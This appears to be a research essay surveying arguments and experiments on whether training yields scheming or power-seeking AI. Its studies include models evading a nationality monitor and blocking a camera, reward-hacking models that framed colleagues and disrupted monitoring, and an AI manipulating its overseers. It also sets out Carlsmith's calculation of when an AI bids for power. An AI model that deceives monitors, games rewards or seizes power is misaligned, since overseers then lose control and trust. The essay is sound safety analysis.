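More than one goal usually fits the same training scores, and researchers use counting arguments to guess which one training will produce. The most disputed counting argument, which Turner attacked in 2024, is that training will probably produce schemers because so many goals could motivate scheming. Schemers are AIs that behave well only so that they can pursue other aims later. Carlsmith's version of the argument depends on good performance in training being a good way to gain power.

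Turner took his four-digit addition example from a draft of Belrose and Pope's *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), which attacks this argument. The published version also answers the objection that networks might learn to add only because they can't represent the many wrong solutions that fit the training problems. It cites work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for doing badly on problems outside the training set. These networks were almost perfect on the training data but scored below 53 per cent on new data, where guessing would give 50. Networks trained in the ordinary way scored 98.5 per cent. Networks can therefore represent the bad solutions, which are often very near the good one, but ordinary training does not produce them.

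Belrose and Pope blame the failure of such counts on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to favour any. It works for dice because people make them so that each side is equally likely to come up. Elsewhere the probabilities depend on how we divide up the possibilities, as they did with the robot's states. They conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

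Some readers replied that a counting argument doesn't need equal weights. One argued that weighting goals by how simple they are to specify leads to the same conclusion. The reader reasoned that "pursue whatever happens to be stored here" is a shorter specification than "pursue helpfulness" because it doesn't have to describe helpfulness or any other particular goal, and that nearly everything that might be stored there would be a bad goal.

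Another reader wondered what counting goals adds once they have weights. If a coin comes up heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that the bias is close to 60 per cent. This reader also mentioned CoinRun, a game in which an agent ran to the end of the level instead of to the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training levels fixed this, although countless strange goals would also have fitted the new levels.

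Both replies rightly make the outcome depend on what training actually tends to produce. Belrose and Pope also have good reason to reject equal weights. But rejecting a bad argument for scheming doesn't justify an estimate of 0.1 per cent, which would require evidence that training favours something else.

Good results on new problems are weaker evidence than they seem that training confines an AI's goals to its task. A network that has only memorised its sums will fail on new ones. But a schemer that understands its situation would do well on new tasks for the same reason it did well on the old ones. The success of deep learning is therefore excellent evidence that training finds general skills, but only weak evidence about which goals those skills serve.

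Belrose and Pope offer some relevant evidence. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically in response to subtle signs that nobody can stop it. This seems a fair point against scheming, but it may also count against goals with sharp limits, because a system whose goal ends with the episode has to change abruptly too.

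The dispute continues. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, restates the counting argument with the condition that it holds only when there is no strong reason to expect the rarer outcome. Engineers try to supply such a reason, so whether the argument applies depends almost entirely on how well they succeed.

### Whether the system has one aim

Counting goals also assumes that a system has a goal. Belrose and Pope call this assumption "goal realism", the view that the network contains something like a slot for a goal and an engine that pursues whatever is in the slot. They think training is unlikely to produce this, because an engine that could serve any goal would have to keep a lot of information that is useless for its actual task. In their view, a system instead learns many habits suited to different contexts, and people describe the pattern as a goal afterwards.

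They also doubt that a goal explicitly written into a system would control everything it does. For example, a hospital program might use a language model to generate many plans for an operation, estimate each plan's chance of leading to a lawsuit, and pick the plan with the lowest estimate. With a huge number of plans to choose from, it might choose one in which the staff keep cleaning the room and never operate. It would be much less likely to blackmail the hospital into cancelling all surgery, because the estimates come from ordinary medical records, and nothing in them makes blackmail look like the safest plan.

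The example shows that more search doesn't always make a program more ambitious, but this depends on the scoring. A program that learned its estimates from years of running hospitals, including which actions prevented lawsuits, would have more opportunity to learn that influence over lawyers helps.

Grace had described something similar in 2022. A thermostat pushes a room towards a temperature without being much of an agent. A slightly better one might also control the windows. A system at the far end of the range pursues a room temperature of 68 degrees so consistently that it pays for research and builds a mining empire. Grace thinks useful AI systems could stay well short of that extreme. A household robot might run on a huge number of rules such as "if in the hallway, move north", and a system employed by Walmart might behave like someone trying to make Walmart profitable, without using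 every possible means to do so.

A robot that follows rules about hallways has no obvious reason to resist being switched off, however we describe its final goal. But such rules are least useful in long projects with new obstacles. Ngo and colleagues expect developers to move towards systems that plan, because planning makes good use of limited data and matters most when actions have distant effects. Grace sees economic pressure both towards and away from agents, and treats the strength of these pressures as an empirical question.

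By 2026 Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was making part of this case. He describes the usual argument as a claim about generalisation, in which a model trained to write apps, prove theorems and design drugs learns that gaining power helps with all of these tasks, then applies that lesson in the real world. He objects that this assumes a model "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal", which is not what Anthropic's researchers find. According to Amodei, models first learn from human writing and pick up a vast range of humanlike motivations, or "personas", from it. Later training is thought to select among these personas more than it creates a new goal. It can also teach a model how to do its tasks, so the model needn't work out its methods from the goal alone.

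Some readers of the essay objected that an AI system without a drive towards power would be too weak for the ambitious work people want from AI, and that somebody could always build a stronger system that had one. One defender of Amodei replied that a programming agent could follow the argument for taking over the world and still not act on it, because training had shaped it to write code, not to maximise the probability that the code gets written. Similarly, a person who learned to write software by writing it may fully understand that owning the company would help, and still just write the code. The objection is more convincing as a claim about fierce competition between AI systems than about any particular system on sale.

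Amodei still thinks models could be dangerous. He expects some of the many strange behaviours that training produces to be persistent and destructive, and he expects models to become more coherent as they learn to do longer tasks. A model might imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction, or decide that it is playing a video game where the aim is to defeat everyone else. It might even have a power-hungry personality, much as some people like the idea of being an evil mastermind more than anything the mastermind is trying to achieve. He is therefore less worried about the single route to danger in the usual argument, and more worried about behaviour nobody predicted.

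The personas are suggestive but limited evidence. Amodei is reporting on his own company's models, and the comparison with human motives can support either side, since many people have long-term ambitions. A mixture of motives might restrain power-seeking, as Thorstad's other values keep him from robbing banks, but it might also include one far-reaching motive that affects behavior only when an opportunity appears.

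Another way to keep a goal narrow is to write it down. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini argued in 2023 that language agents make AI safer. These programs call a language model repeatedly and store their goals and plans as text that people can read and change. If the text tells an agent to book a flight by noon, its written goal is limited to that task. Storing a goal as text has an advantage over leaving it hidden in a network's connections. But the language model that reads the text was itself trained, so the written goal governs the agent only to the extent that the model follows it.

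### How far the aim extends

Ngo and colleagues suggest that even if a system has a goal that fits its training perfectly, the goal may have no time limit, because limits can take extra work to represent. "Follow instructions" may be simpler for a network to represent than "follow instructions in English" or "follow instructions up to a certain time step". InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions mainly in English, also followed them in French. Networks trained on certain kinds of calculation can often handle longer problems than any in their training.

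People extend their goals in the same way. Our ancestors evolved to want approval from the few people around them, and some people now seek it from millions of strangers or from generations not yet born.

Belrose and Pope object that "simple" is ambiguous. A goal that takes few words to state in English may be complicated for a network to represent. If "simple" instead means easy for training to find, then calling broad goals simple assumes what the argument was supposed to show. How far a system's goals extend probably also depends on what it knows. An agent that has only played one video game may be unable to represent anything after the game, so its goals can hardly extend that far. A language model has read about next week, next year and the distant future, so its goals could extend beyond its task.

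A broad aim needn't involve seeking power, either. A system that follows instructions in every language and at every hour has a very broad aim, but it would also follow an instruction to shut down. The worrying case is a system that aims for a result in the world, such as working software, which keeps its value after the person who asked for it has left.

We can't infer which kind of aim a system has from its good behaviour on a small task. Ngo debated this with a reader who claimed that even a goal like placing a strawberry on a plate leads to catastrophe once we spell out the details for a superintelligence. Ngo replied that he was a general intelligence himself and could have that goal without causing a catastrophe. The reader asked him to imagine waking up as a giant robot on another planet, where foolish aliens order him to put a berry on a plate. The reader then asked whether he would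 do it, given that he could easily overpower the aliens and rescue his friends on Earth.

The story shows that obedience in ordinary situations is compatible with much larger aims, which become visible only when there is a chance to act on them. It doesn't show that bounded goals are impossible, and Ngo was right that it is circular to assume goals are unbounded unless something special limits them.

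Carlsmith distinguishes two ways a system could end up with goals that extend beyond the training episode. It might acquire them whether or not they motivate it to score well in training. For example, an aim such as producing working software might have no end date, and this might not lower the system's score. Or training might produce a long-term goal because that goal motivates the system to score well. As Ngo and colleagues had argued, a system that wants to achieve something next year has a motive to score well now, so that training doesn't change its goal.

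In the second route, caring about next year can raise the system's score by making it try harder today, even though nothing that happens next year affects that score. For this to happen, the system has to understand that it is in training, plan far ahead, and believe that scoring well will help bring about what it wants. Training must also be more likely to produce this motive than others that raise the score, such as wanting to do the task well, which doesn't require long-term planning.

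Developers can try to counter both routes. During training, they could offer the system a server it can keep afterwards in exchange for 0.1 of its score. A system that naively wants resources for later will accept, score lower, and be changed by training. Repeating this with many kinds of bait might remove quite a few long-term goals. But a system that already understands training will refuse the server, take the full score and keep its goal. Developers would therefore need to use the bait after the system begins to care about the future but before it understands that its answers are being scored.

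## 2021 to 2026: experiments on how training shapes the reach of goals

Arguments about episodes do not establish what a trained system will pursue once its situation changes. Researchers can test this by training a system, changing its surroundings and observing what it pursues. The first experiments of this kind used small video games. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that an agent can keep its skills in a new setting but use them for something its trainers never rewarded, which they call goal misgeneralisation.

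### Collecting keys and shields that are no longer useful

The researchers' best-known case is CoinRun, in which an agent ran past the coin to the end of the level. Another of their games, Keys and Chests, is more relevant to the dispute about resources. The agent explores a maze and collects keys, each of which opens one chest, but it earns a reward only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key made sense. The researchers then tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, even though half the keys had nothing to open. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the icons that showed the keys it already held.

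The agent collected more keys than it needed to open the chests, as if keys were valuable in themselves, perhaps because keys turn up more often than rewards and are therefore easier to learn from. Turner and Ngo predicted that training could similarly lead AI systems to value money and influence in themselves. The game shows that a very small network can come to overvalue a useful resource, though keys give it no power over anyone.

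In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues trained agents that gain a point for each apple and lose one whenever a monster catches them. The agents can also pick up shields, which earn nothing but destroy a monster on contact. One agent trained on 25-step episodes and another on 200-step episodes, and both were then tested for 200 steps. Monsters are almost always around in the first 25 steps, so shields are useful. Later, the agents have often destroyed all the monsters. The agent trained on short episodes kept collecting shields anyway, and ended up with more shields and fewer apples than the other agent. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which were long enough to include time without monsters, behaved almost exactly like the 200-step agent.

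Shorter episodes gave the agent too little experience of when to stop, so it learned a habit that it continued after the habit stopped being useful, rather than the narrower goal we might expect. The habit, "pick up the nearest shield", has no end date, but it requires no foresight, so an agent following it would have no reason to prevent a shutdown next week.

Training can also produce behaviour that is too short-sighted to earn the most reward. In another of Shah and colleagues' worlds, the agent earns points for chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more of them are standing. The world never resets, so the best policy is to leave enough trees for the future. The agent first learned to chop as fast as it could, usually destroyed the whole forest, and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave enough trees standing.

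### How much the games can tell us

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to go wrong, so the examples give little information about how often this happens in practice. More varied training fixed several of the failures, and in CoinRun, moving the coin in a few levels helped a great deal. Varied training helped less in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner, then trained others with the cheese placed at random in increasingly large areas around that corner. The agents kept using the corner as a guide until the area was quite large.

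*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, a follow-up from 2025, helps explain why rare exceptions may not be enough to correct an agent's goal. If the coin is away from the end in one level out of every thousand, an agent that always runs to the end loses only 0.1 per cent of its average score, so training hardly corrects it. The paper recommends training on regret, which is the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score in the same level. In the odd level that gap is the entire reward, so a method designed to shrink the largest gap will concentrate on that level. In grid worlds, such methods were more robust than training on randomly generated levels, though they didn't always find the ideal policy. They still depend on the training levels including the odd case.

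A deeper objection is that these agents may not have goals. Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agent has one component that chooses moves and another that estimates how much reward is still to come. The second component's estimates were highest when the agent stood by the wall at the end of the level. When the researchers made that wall permeable, the agent walked through it and kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. The two components had learned different things, so it is hard to say what the agent as a whole was aiming for. This result fits Belrose and Pope's doubts about "goal realism".

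Language models show a similar attraction to useless objects. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an agent that had to reach a goal square in a grid. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent reliably fetched the key first. When the experimenters removed the door, the key still influenced what the agent did. They conjecture that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. If so, a learned habit was interfering with the new task, which is very different from the agent planning to acquire keys.

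### Cutting off credit for later steps

The strongest evidence that training can keep behaviour close to the task comes from Google DeepMind. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary reinforcement learning with a method called "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, a late reward also strengthens earlier steps, whereas MONA strengthens each step only according to that step's own reward. That reward can include an overseer's approval for steps that look likely to help later, but the overseer has to give it before seeing how they turn out.

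In their first experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. It earned a reward for correct tests in the first step and for passing them in the second, but not for making them thorough. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy. Its measured score rose, but its programs did badly on separate high-quality tests. The MONA model had a lower measured score but wrote better programs. Both methods used the same rewards, and the researchers repeated each ten times.

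Writing an easy test gets the model no extra reward at that step but more reward at the next one. Buying a server for a long project is similar, because the benefit comes later. The experiment is therefore some evidence about how models treat resources, even though the model never acquired any.

In the second test, the model rewrote a loan application, then approved or rejected it using only the rewritten version. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality in the rewrite. In the artificial data, the correct decision always matched nationality but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70 per cent of the time. The ordinarily trained model learned to convey nationality without the monitor catching it, by describing the same facts more or less favourably. The MONA model performed about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality on an application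 did not affect its performance.

In the third test, the researchers varied how far ahead the agent optimised. An agent in a small grid receives a reward of 1 for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 for every step it takes. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. By first blocking the camera with one box, the agent can push both boxes in and collect the reward twice. Without discounting, this increases its total reward if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps. An agent that optimised one step at a time, guided by good approval feedback, did not block the camera. Blocking became more likely as the optimisation horizon grew.

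Two of these tests have only two steps, and the third is a toy problem. The researchers also told the programming model to be a "bad programmer" at first, so that it had room to improve, and they think this affected what it learned. MONA doesn't stop cheating that takes a single step, such as writing a program that contains the expected answers. Its protection also disappears if approval depends on results. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the loan decision a frozen copy of the model later made, the model learned to send signals to the copy.

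The result is about what training rewards rather than what the model wants. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA removes reinforcement learning's incentive for multi-step cheating but doesn't guarantee that a model will avoid it, because the model may have picked up a tendency towards it in some other way. An accident in the loan test supports this caution. In one experiment they mistakenly reversed the monitor so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, but the ordinarily trained model still avoided mentioning it, probably because of its earlier training.

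### Patience within an episode

Developers have a reason to avoid very myopic training because it gives up good strategies that no overseer would have thought of. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), nearly all frameworks for training language models set the discount rate to 1, and many setups give a single reward at the end. A success 100 steps away therefore counts in full, whereas at a rate of 0.99 it would count for about 37 per cent of its value.

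This discount rate is part of the training process, so the model doesn't automatically adopt it. But changing what training rewards does change how far ahead a model appears to plan. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) reports an experiment with models that gather information through a series of actions. Models rewarded for the final outcome behaved most like an ideal planner that considers all the remaining steps, while those rewarded for immediate progress behaved most like a rule that considers only the next step.

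A lower discount rate can simply make a system quicker. In *GEM* (2025), a small Qwen3 model had to guess a number between 1 and 50, with a hint to go higher or lower after each guess. Lower rates led to fewer turns and pushed the model towards halving the remaining range each time. Halving is a better strategy for the task, and finishing sooner leaves the model less time for anything else.

*Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) is the closest match to the question about longer tasks. It concerns agents that work by typing commands into a computer. Agents trained on the shortest of three horizons tended to give up too soon. Those trained on a horizon three times as long persisted for a useful length of time, while those trained on one four times as long as the shortest kept acting when there was no need to. This is a practical problem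 for anyone who hopes that tasks will stay bounded. But continuing to act is different from gathering resources, and the agents may just have been bad at recognising that they were done.

### Cheating that sometimes spreads

Behaviour can also spread beyond a task when one bad habit leads to others. Late in 2025, Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat on its coding tasks then misbehaved in unrelated tests, according to *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* by Golechha, Black and Bloom. In March 2026, they tried to reproduce the finding at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models, two from the Olmo 3 family and two from GPT-OSS, ranging from 7 to 120 billion parameters.

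Researchers trained two Olmo models and two GPT-OSS models on hard programming problems and left three loopholes open. One loophole was to make the program exit before the tests could check anything. In one version, the instructions described the loopholes and told the model not to use them, but all four models learned to use them in most of the runs. In another version, the researchers first trained the models on about 70,000 invented documents describing the loopholes, then gave no hints during the programming tasks. Only the two Olmo models learned to cheat in that version.

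The wider misbehaviour was much less regular. These are the results for the Olmo models trained on the documents, with two runs for each model that differed only in their random starting point:

| Model and run | Overall misbehaviour score | Framed a colleague | Disrupted monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, second | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, first | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
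| Olmo 32B, second | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

Most of the overall increase comes from one test, in which the rate of framing a colleague was an alarming 65 per cent. To see how much of the increase was due to cheating, Golechha and colleagues also trained comparison models in the same way but with the loopholes closed. The larger Olmo model clearly misbehaved more than its comparison model. The evidence is weaker for the smaller one, because its comparison model had also begun to misbehave slightly more. The documents alone had raised the scores of two models before they did any programming, an effect Anthropic hadn't found in its own model.

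Golechha and colleagues suggest that a model may go from learning that it does bad things to learning that it is a bad model. This would fit Amodei's view that training selects among personas. The researchers also suspect that a model can memorise three loopholes without learning anything general, because there are so few. A reader found evidence of memorising when he deleted the written reasoning of one of their models and let it continue from there. The model cheated in all 20 attempts.

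So learned cheating can spread, but these results don't show that a goal has spread. Framing a colleague is wrong, but it isn't a step towards a distant aim. A test of exfiltration (a model getting itself out of its developers' control) would have been more relevant to power, but the researchers dropped it because it required decoding a simple cipher and most open models scored zero.

### Errors that vary from one attempt to the next

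Some researchers think advanced systems will fail mostly by being erratic. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same task many times and split their errors into bias, which stays the same across attempts, and variance, which changes. They define "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error, so it is 0 if a model always fails in the same way and 1 if its failures have no consistent direction.

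For programming, they recorded which unit tests the model's code passed. If the code passes a given test in a share *p* of attempts, the average squared error is 1 − *p*, the squared bias is (1 − *p*)² and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). Incoherence is the variance divided by the error, which equals *p*. A model therefore has an incoherence of 0.9 on a test it passes 90 per cent of the time, and 0.1 on one it passes 10 per cent of the time. The model counts as highly coherent on the test it usually fails, even if it fails only because it doesn't know how to write the program.

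Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance between attempts. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions. They tended to be less coherent on the hardest questions, though that trend was noisy. The researchers conclude that advanced systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

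Critics responded quickly. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the paper switches between its technical definition of incoherence and the ordinary meaning of the word. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments don't establish the paper's conclusion. It focuses on the main experiment, which groups questions by how much reasoning they required. Questions that take more reasoning are usually harder, so difficulty could explain the pattern.

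Hägele and colleagues had partly controlled for question difficulty by comparing attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts was about as accurate as the shorter half but considerably more incoherent, so difficulty can't be the whole explanation. This doesn't prove that length causes incoherence, because a model whose reasoning has already become incoherent may continue for longer. When the researchers instead gave models a larger reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly in all but one model.

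Hägele and colleagues' most relevant experiment for this dispute trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they learned which point to aim for sooner than they learned to move towards it reliably. If large AI agents develop in the same way, they may have a fairly stable aim well before they can carry out long plans for it, and better error correction would then make them more dangerous. Hägele and colleagues also found that averaging several answers reduces variance, but an agent acting in the world usually can't undo a step and try again.

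Their measure can also miss a stable motive. Suppose an agent rents unnecessary servers in all 30 attempts at a task, and its code fails a different test each time. The measure would classify its errors as incoherent because it compares only the test results with the desired ones. The researchers also chose tasks where they believed training had rewarded roughly the right thing. They worry that consistent errors would come to outweigh inconsistent ones where training had not done so.

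*Technical Report* (2025), a study of goal drift in language-model agents, found that goals can change during a long run without further training. It gave agents a main goal, then had them work towards an instrumental one for a while. The longer they did so, the further their stated goals at the end were from the original one, and their actions drifted too. Some runs were over 140,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). The agents may have begun to value the instrumental goal for its own sake, or may simply have continued a pattern from their recent behaviour.

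### The missing measurement

None of these experiments measures whether longer training episodes make an AI system want resources that outlast its task. MONA varied how far into the future rewards counted in training, but measured cheating. The study of command-line agents varied the training horizon and measured persistence. Golechha and colleagues varied whether cheating was possible and measured misbehaviour outside the task. The agents that hoarded keys and shields provide the closest evidence about resources, but the items they hoarded were worthless after the game.

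A direct test would be to train copies of one model on similar work, some in hour-long episodes and others in week-long ones. After finishing, each copy could either stop or take a minute to keep a server that was of no use for the task. Some copies should be told that more work is coming, since even an agent that cares only about its tasks might keep the server for later work. If the week-long copies kept it more often than the hour-long copies when no more work was coming, their training would have given them an interest in resources that extended beyond the task.

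## From some incentive to a decision to seize power

Even if training gave AI systems an interest in resources beyond their tasks, we would still need to know whether they would stop at something like keeping a spare server or go as far as taking control of the world. The argument for catastrophe depends on the disempowerment claim, the strongest of the three claims that Thorstad separates, on which many agents would pursue power until humanity permanently lost control.

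His main target is an argument from Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Carlsmith argued that by 2070 people would be able to build powerful AI agents and would have reason to, but would find it much harder to build safe ones than flawed ones that still looked attractive to use. Some of the flawed agents would seek power over people, and this power-seeking could grow until humanity had lost all control. He put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5 per cent, then raised it to over 10 per cent in May 2022.

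Thorstad doesn't think the 2021 theorems fill the gap. A proof that agents tend to avoid shutdown helps explain why people might fail to stop an AI that was already trying to take over, but it doesn't show that the AI would try. An agent whose goal is to save the whales could also want to be in the best possible position to achieve it.

### How bad a flawed goal has to be

An AI system is misaligned if it has goals that people don't want it to have. Thorstad points out that the misalignment could be trivial, as with a system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea. A misaligned system would accept the disempowerment of humanity only if it cared far too little about that outcome, or cared so much about something else that the amount it could realistically get would outweigh humanity's disempowerment.

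A cap on how much an agent can value its goal can affect whether it decides to seize power. Suppose an agent assigns −100 to the loss of human control and 1 to every million cups of tea. It would accept the loss in exchange for more than 100 million cups. But if the value of tea stopped rising at 50 million cups, the agent would not accept the loss for any amount of tea.

People who expect severe misalignment often point to badly specified rewards. In an example from Stuart Russell, an AI told to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives tumours to every living person, because that is the fastest way to run medical trials. Real cases are much milder. One agent, rewarded for seeing few dry tomatoes, put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them.

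Thorstad accepts that such errors happen and that some will go undetected. But he says that no known case of a goal going wrong outside training comes close to the scale the argument requires, and that many of the cases involve very simple systems. He doubts a superintelligence would take its instructions as literally as the one in Russell's story, since even existing language models understand a lot about morality.

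To illustrate this, Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours, it refused, saying that the point of curing cancer was to save lives and end suffering. He notes that GPT-4o, though far from the best model available, recognised that other aims mattered when he had given it only one.

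Like GPT-4o's answer about hoarding keys, this is better evidence of what the model understood than of what an AI would do, because GPT-4o had no real laboratory or patients and so gave up nothing by refusing.

The refusal may not have come from comparing plans, either. Carlsmith observes that a language model can write a decent business plan without choosing its words by predicting their consequences. It can also give a moral answer this way. If developers used the model inside an agent that did choose actions by their consequences, that agent might apply a different standard.

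A schemer would also have a reason to give the answer GPT-4o gave. Thorstad himself says that a system that wanted to disempower people would hardly help itself by announcing its plans.

### The conditions for a bid for power

In February 2025 Carlsmith wrote that people too often leave the idea of instrumental convergence "amorphous", and that he had done so himself, including to some extent in his 2021 report. Finding one thing an AI wants that power would help it get isn't enough. We also have to ask what else it wants, what it would have to do to gain power, and what it could do instead.

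First, the AI has to choose plans by comparing their likely results and then act on them. It also has to stick to a plan long enough to carry it out, unlike a person who resolves to go to the gym every day and soon stops going.

An AI must also think of seizing power before it can decide to do it. Most employees never think about embezzling, and would reject the idea if they did. But a man with no sense of guilt might never think of robbing his elderly neighbour, even though he would be happy to do it. Carlsmith considers it more worrying to rely on an AI like this man, because people would be safe only while it kept making the mistake, by its own standards, of overlooking the option.

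The AI also has to care at least a little about results in the world, and over a long enough period to gain power and use it. An AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task may have no time to break into other computers, however useful they would be. The period it needs depends on how quickly it can act, so a short time horizon offers less protection against a faster system.

Carlsmith expects companies to build agents that meet or nearly meet these conditions, because companies want AI systems that can carry out a scientific experiment or run a business. He is less certain about the time horizon. Like Grace, he sees no strong commercial argument for AI systems with unlimited horizons, and he thinks many useful tasks are too short to make large-scale power-seeking worthwhile. But some tasks, such as helping a company grow over five years, do require a longer horizon. A long horizon could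 also arise by accident, for example if an AI trained to avoid harm came to care about harm in the distant future.

### Comparing the bid with ordinary conduct

For an AI that meets all these conditions, Carlsmith compares its best bid for power with the best thing it could do otherwise. He uses the example of an employee who could hack into her company's payment system and steal $10 million, with a 50 per cent chance of getting away with it. Besides the chance of success, her decision depends on four factors:

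- **Satisfaction** is how good the ordinary option is for her. She may like her job and her salary.
- **Ambition** is how much she wants what success would bring. She would have the money, but would have to live abroad under a false name.
- **Inhibition** is how much she objects to what she would have to do, which includes lying and stealing.
- **Aversion to failure** is how much she wants to avoid trying and failing. She might simply fail to get into the system, or she might go to prison.

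We can put these factors into a simple calculation. Suppose an agent values success at its task at 1 and failure at 0. Ordinary conduct succeeds with probability *p*. A bid for power works with probability *q*, and if it works, the agent is certain to complete its task. If the bid fails, the agent gets 0. Its moral aversion to making the bid takes away *c*, whether or not the bid works. The agent therefore bids only if

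*q* − *c* > *p*.

With *q* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.2, the bid is worth 0.3. An agent with a hard task, for which *p* = 0.1, makes the bid. An agent with an easy task, for which *p* = 0.9, refrains. Power would be useful to both, since either could finish its task for certain if it had power already, but only the first would try to take it. (Extra resources are likewise worth more to an agent when its task is hard.)

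The result can change if we alter one part of the example at a time:

| Change | Value of the bid | Hard task (*p* = 0.1) | Easy task (*p* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.3 | Bids | Refrains |
| Moral aversion rises to 0.45 | 0.05 | Refrains | Refrains |
| A failed bid is worth −0.5 | 0.05 | Refrains | Refrains |
| Power comes too late to help, and the bid takes the place of the task | −0.2 | Refrains | Refrains |
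| Success at the bid is worth 10 | 4.8 | Bids | Bids |

The last two rows show the effect of different goals. If the agent has a myopic goal and power arrives after the goal's time limit, it has no reason to bid, even if its task is hard. But if it has an uncapped goal and could use power to achieve ten times as much as its ordinary task allows, it bids even if that task is easy. At *p* = 0.9, it would bid if its chance of success were above 11 per cent.

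Developers can therefore try to change what an AI wants, what it can do, or both. Carlsmith thinks researchers have focused too much on two extremes, an AI that people could trust with any amount of power and safeguards that would hold against an AI with the worst possible motives. Societies prevent crime both by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong, and neither method has to work perfectly on its own.

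### Paying an AI not to rebel

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes a combination of this kind. Developers would train AI systems to value each additional unit of resources less than the one before, so that they would prefer $40 for certain to a 50 per cent chance of $100. For example, an agent that values money at the square root of the amount would value the $40 at about 6.3 and the gamble at 5. If such an agent turned out to be misaligned, people could offer it a modest but reliable payment, which it would often prefer to a risky rebellion.

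A capped goal doesn't necessarily have the same effect. If an agent needs $100 for its task and has no use for less, the $40 is worth nothing to it, so it takes the gamble. Whether a limit makes an agent cautious depends on whether people can offer it enough to reach that limit.

One commenter on *Risk-Averse AIs* would be surprised if anything like current training could make this caution carry over to a superintelligence. Forethought replied that it was also unsure, but thought the chance of success was high enough to make the idea worth pursuing.

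### Moral aversion that leaves a way round

The size of *c* depends on what the agent objects to. *The Veto Variable* considers an AI whose goal is the total welfare of humanity. Such an AI would not kill everyone, because that would destroy what it wants to protect, but it might manipulate the few people able to override it.

Suppose 100 people out of eight billion have that ability. Even if manipulating them ruined their lives, this would reduce total human welfare by only about one part in 80 million. If the AI were sure it could do more good without interference, its concern for welfare would hardly restrain it. An aversion to manipulating anyone would restrain it more, because that aversion would not shrink as the population grew.

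This complicates Thorstad's argument from moral understanding. An AI could sincerely reject the plan in Russell's example to infect everyone with cancer, and still deceive its overseers because it believed this would benefit everyone.

### When power is almost free

The calculation changes for an AI that could take over easily. If *q* is 0.99 and *c* is 0.01, the bid is worth 0.98, so the agent with the easy task now bids too. An agent that is already 0.999 sure of success still refrains. If the bid is certain to succeed and *c* is 0, even that agent bids, gaining 0.001.

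Carlsmith thinks much of the classic argument relies on this situation. He gives the example from Bostrom of an AI that takes over the world just to make sure it has produced a single paperclip. Such an AI needs hardly any ambition, because it has practically nothing to lose by trying. (Tarsney also finds instrumental convergence most predictive for agents that could gain near-absolute power.)

Inhibitions also matter less if there are many ways to take over. An AI that refuses to kill people might find a method that doesn't involve killing, or one that doesn't count as killing by its own definition. But even if an AI has a method that is almost certain to work, it might be the only one, and the AI might find it unacceptable.

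Carlsmith suggests that developers might block most methods of seizing power if they had good control over an AI's inhibitions. They could make it averse to lying, manipulation, hacking, and anything else people would disapprove of at the time. They might also make it averse to having such power at all, even if it could get it by acceptable means. Thorstad says most people find ruling the world unappealing as well as impossible. An AI that felt the same way would not take over merely because it could.

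In the later essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (November 2025), Carlsmith argues that an AI's willingness to reject such opportunities matters more for safety than its long-term goals. He would mostly prefer AI systems not to have long-term goals, except where following instructions safely requires them. But he also calls it extremely dangerous to count on AI systems to turn down power if they are smarter than people and have strange motives.

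### Why a small share of dangerous goals could matter

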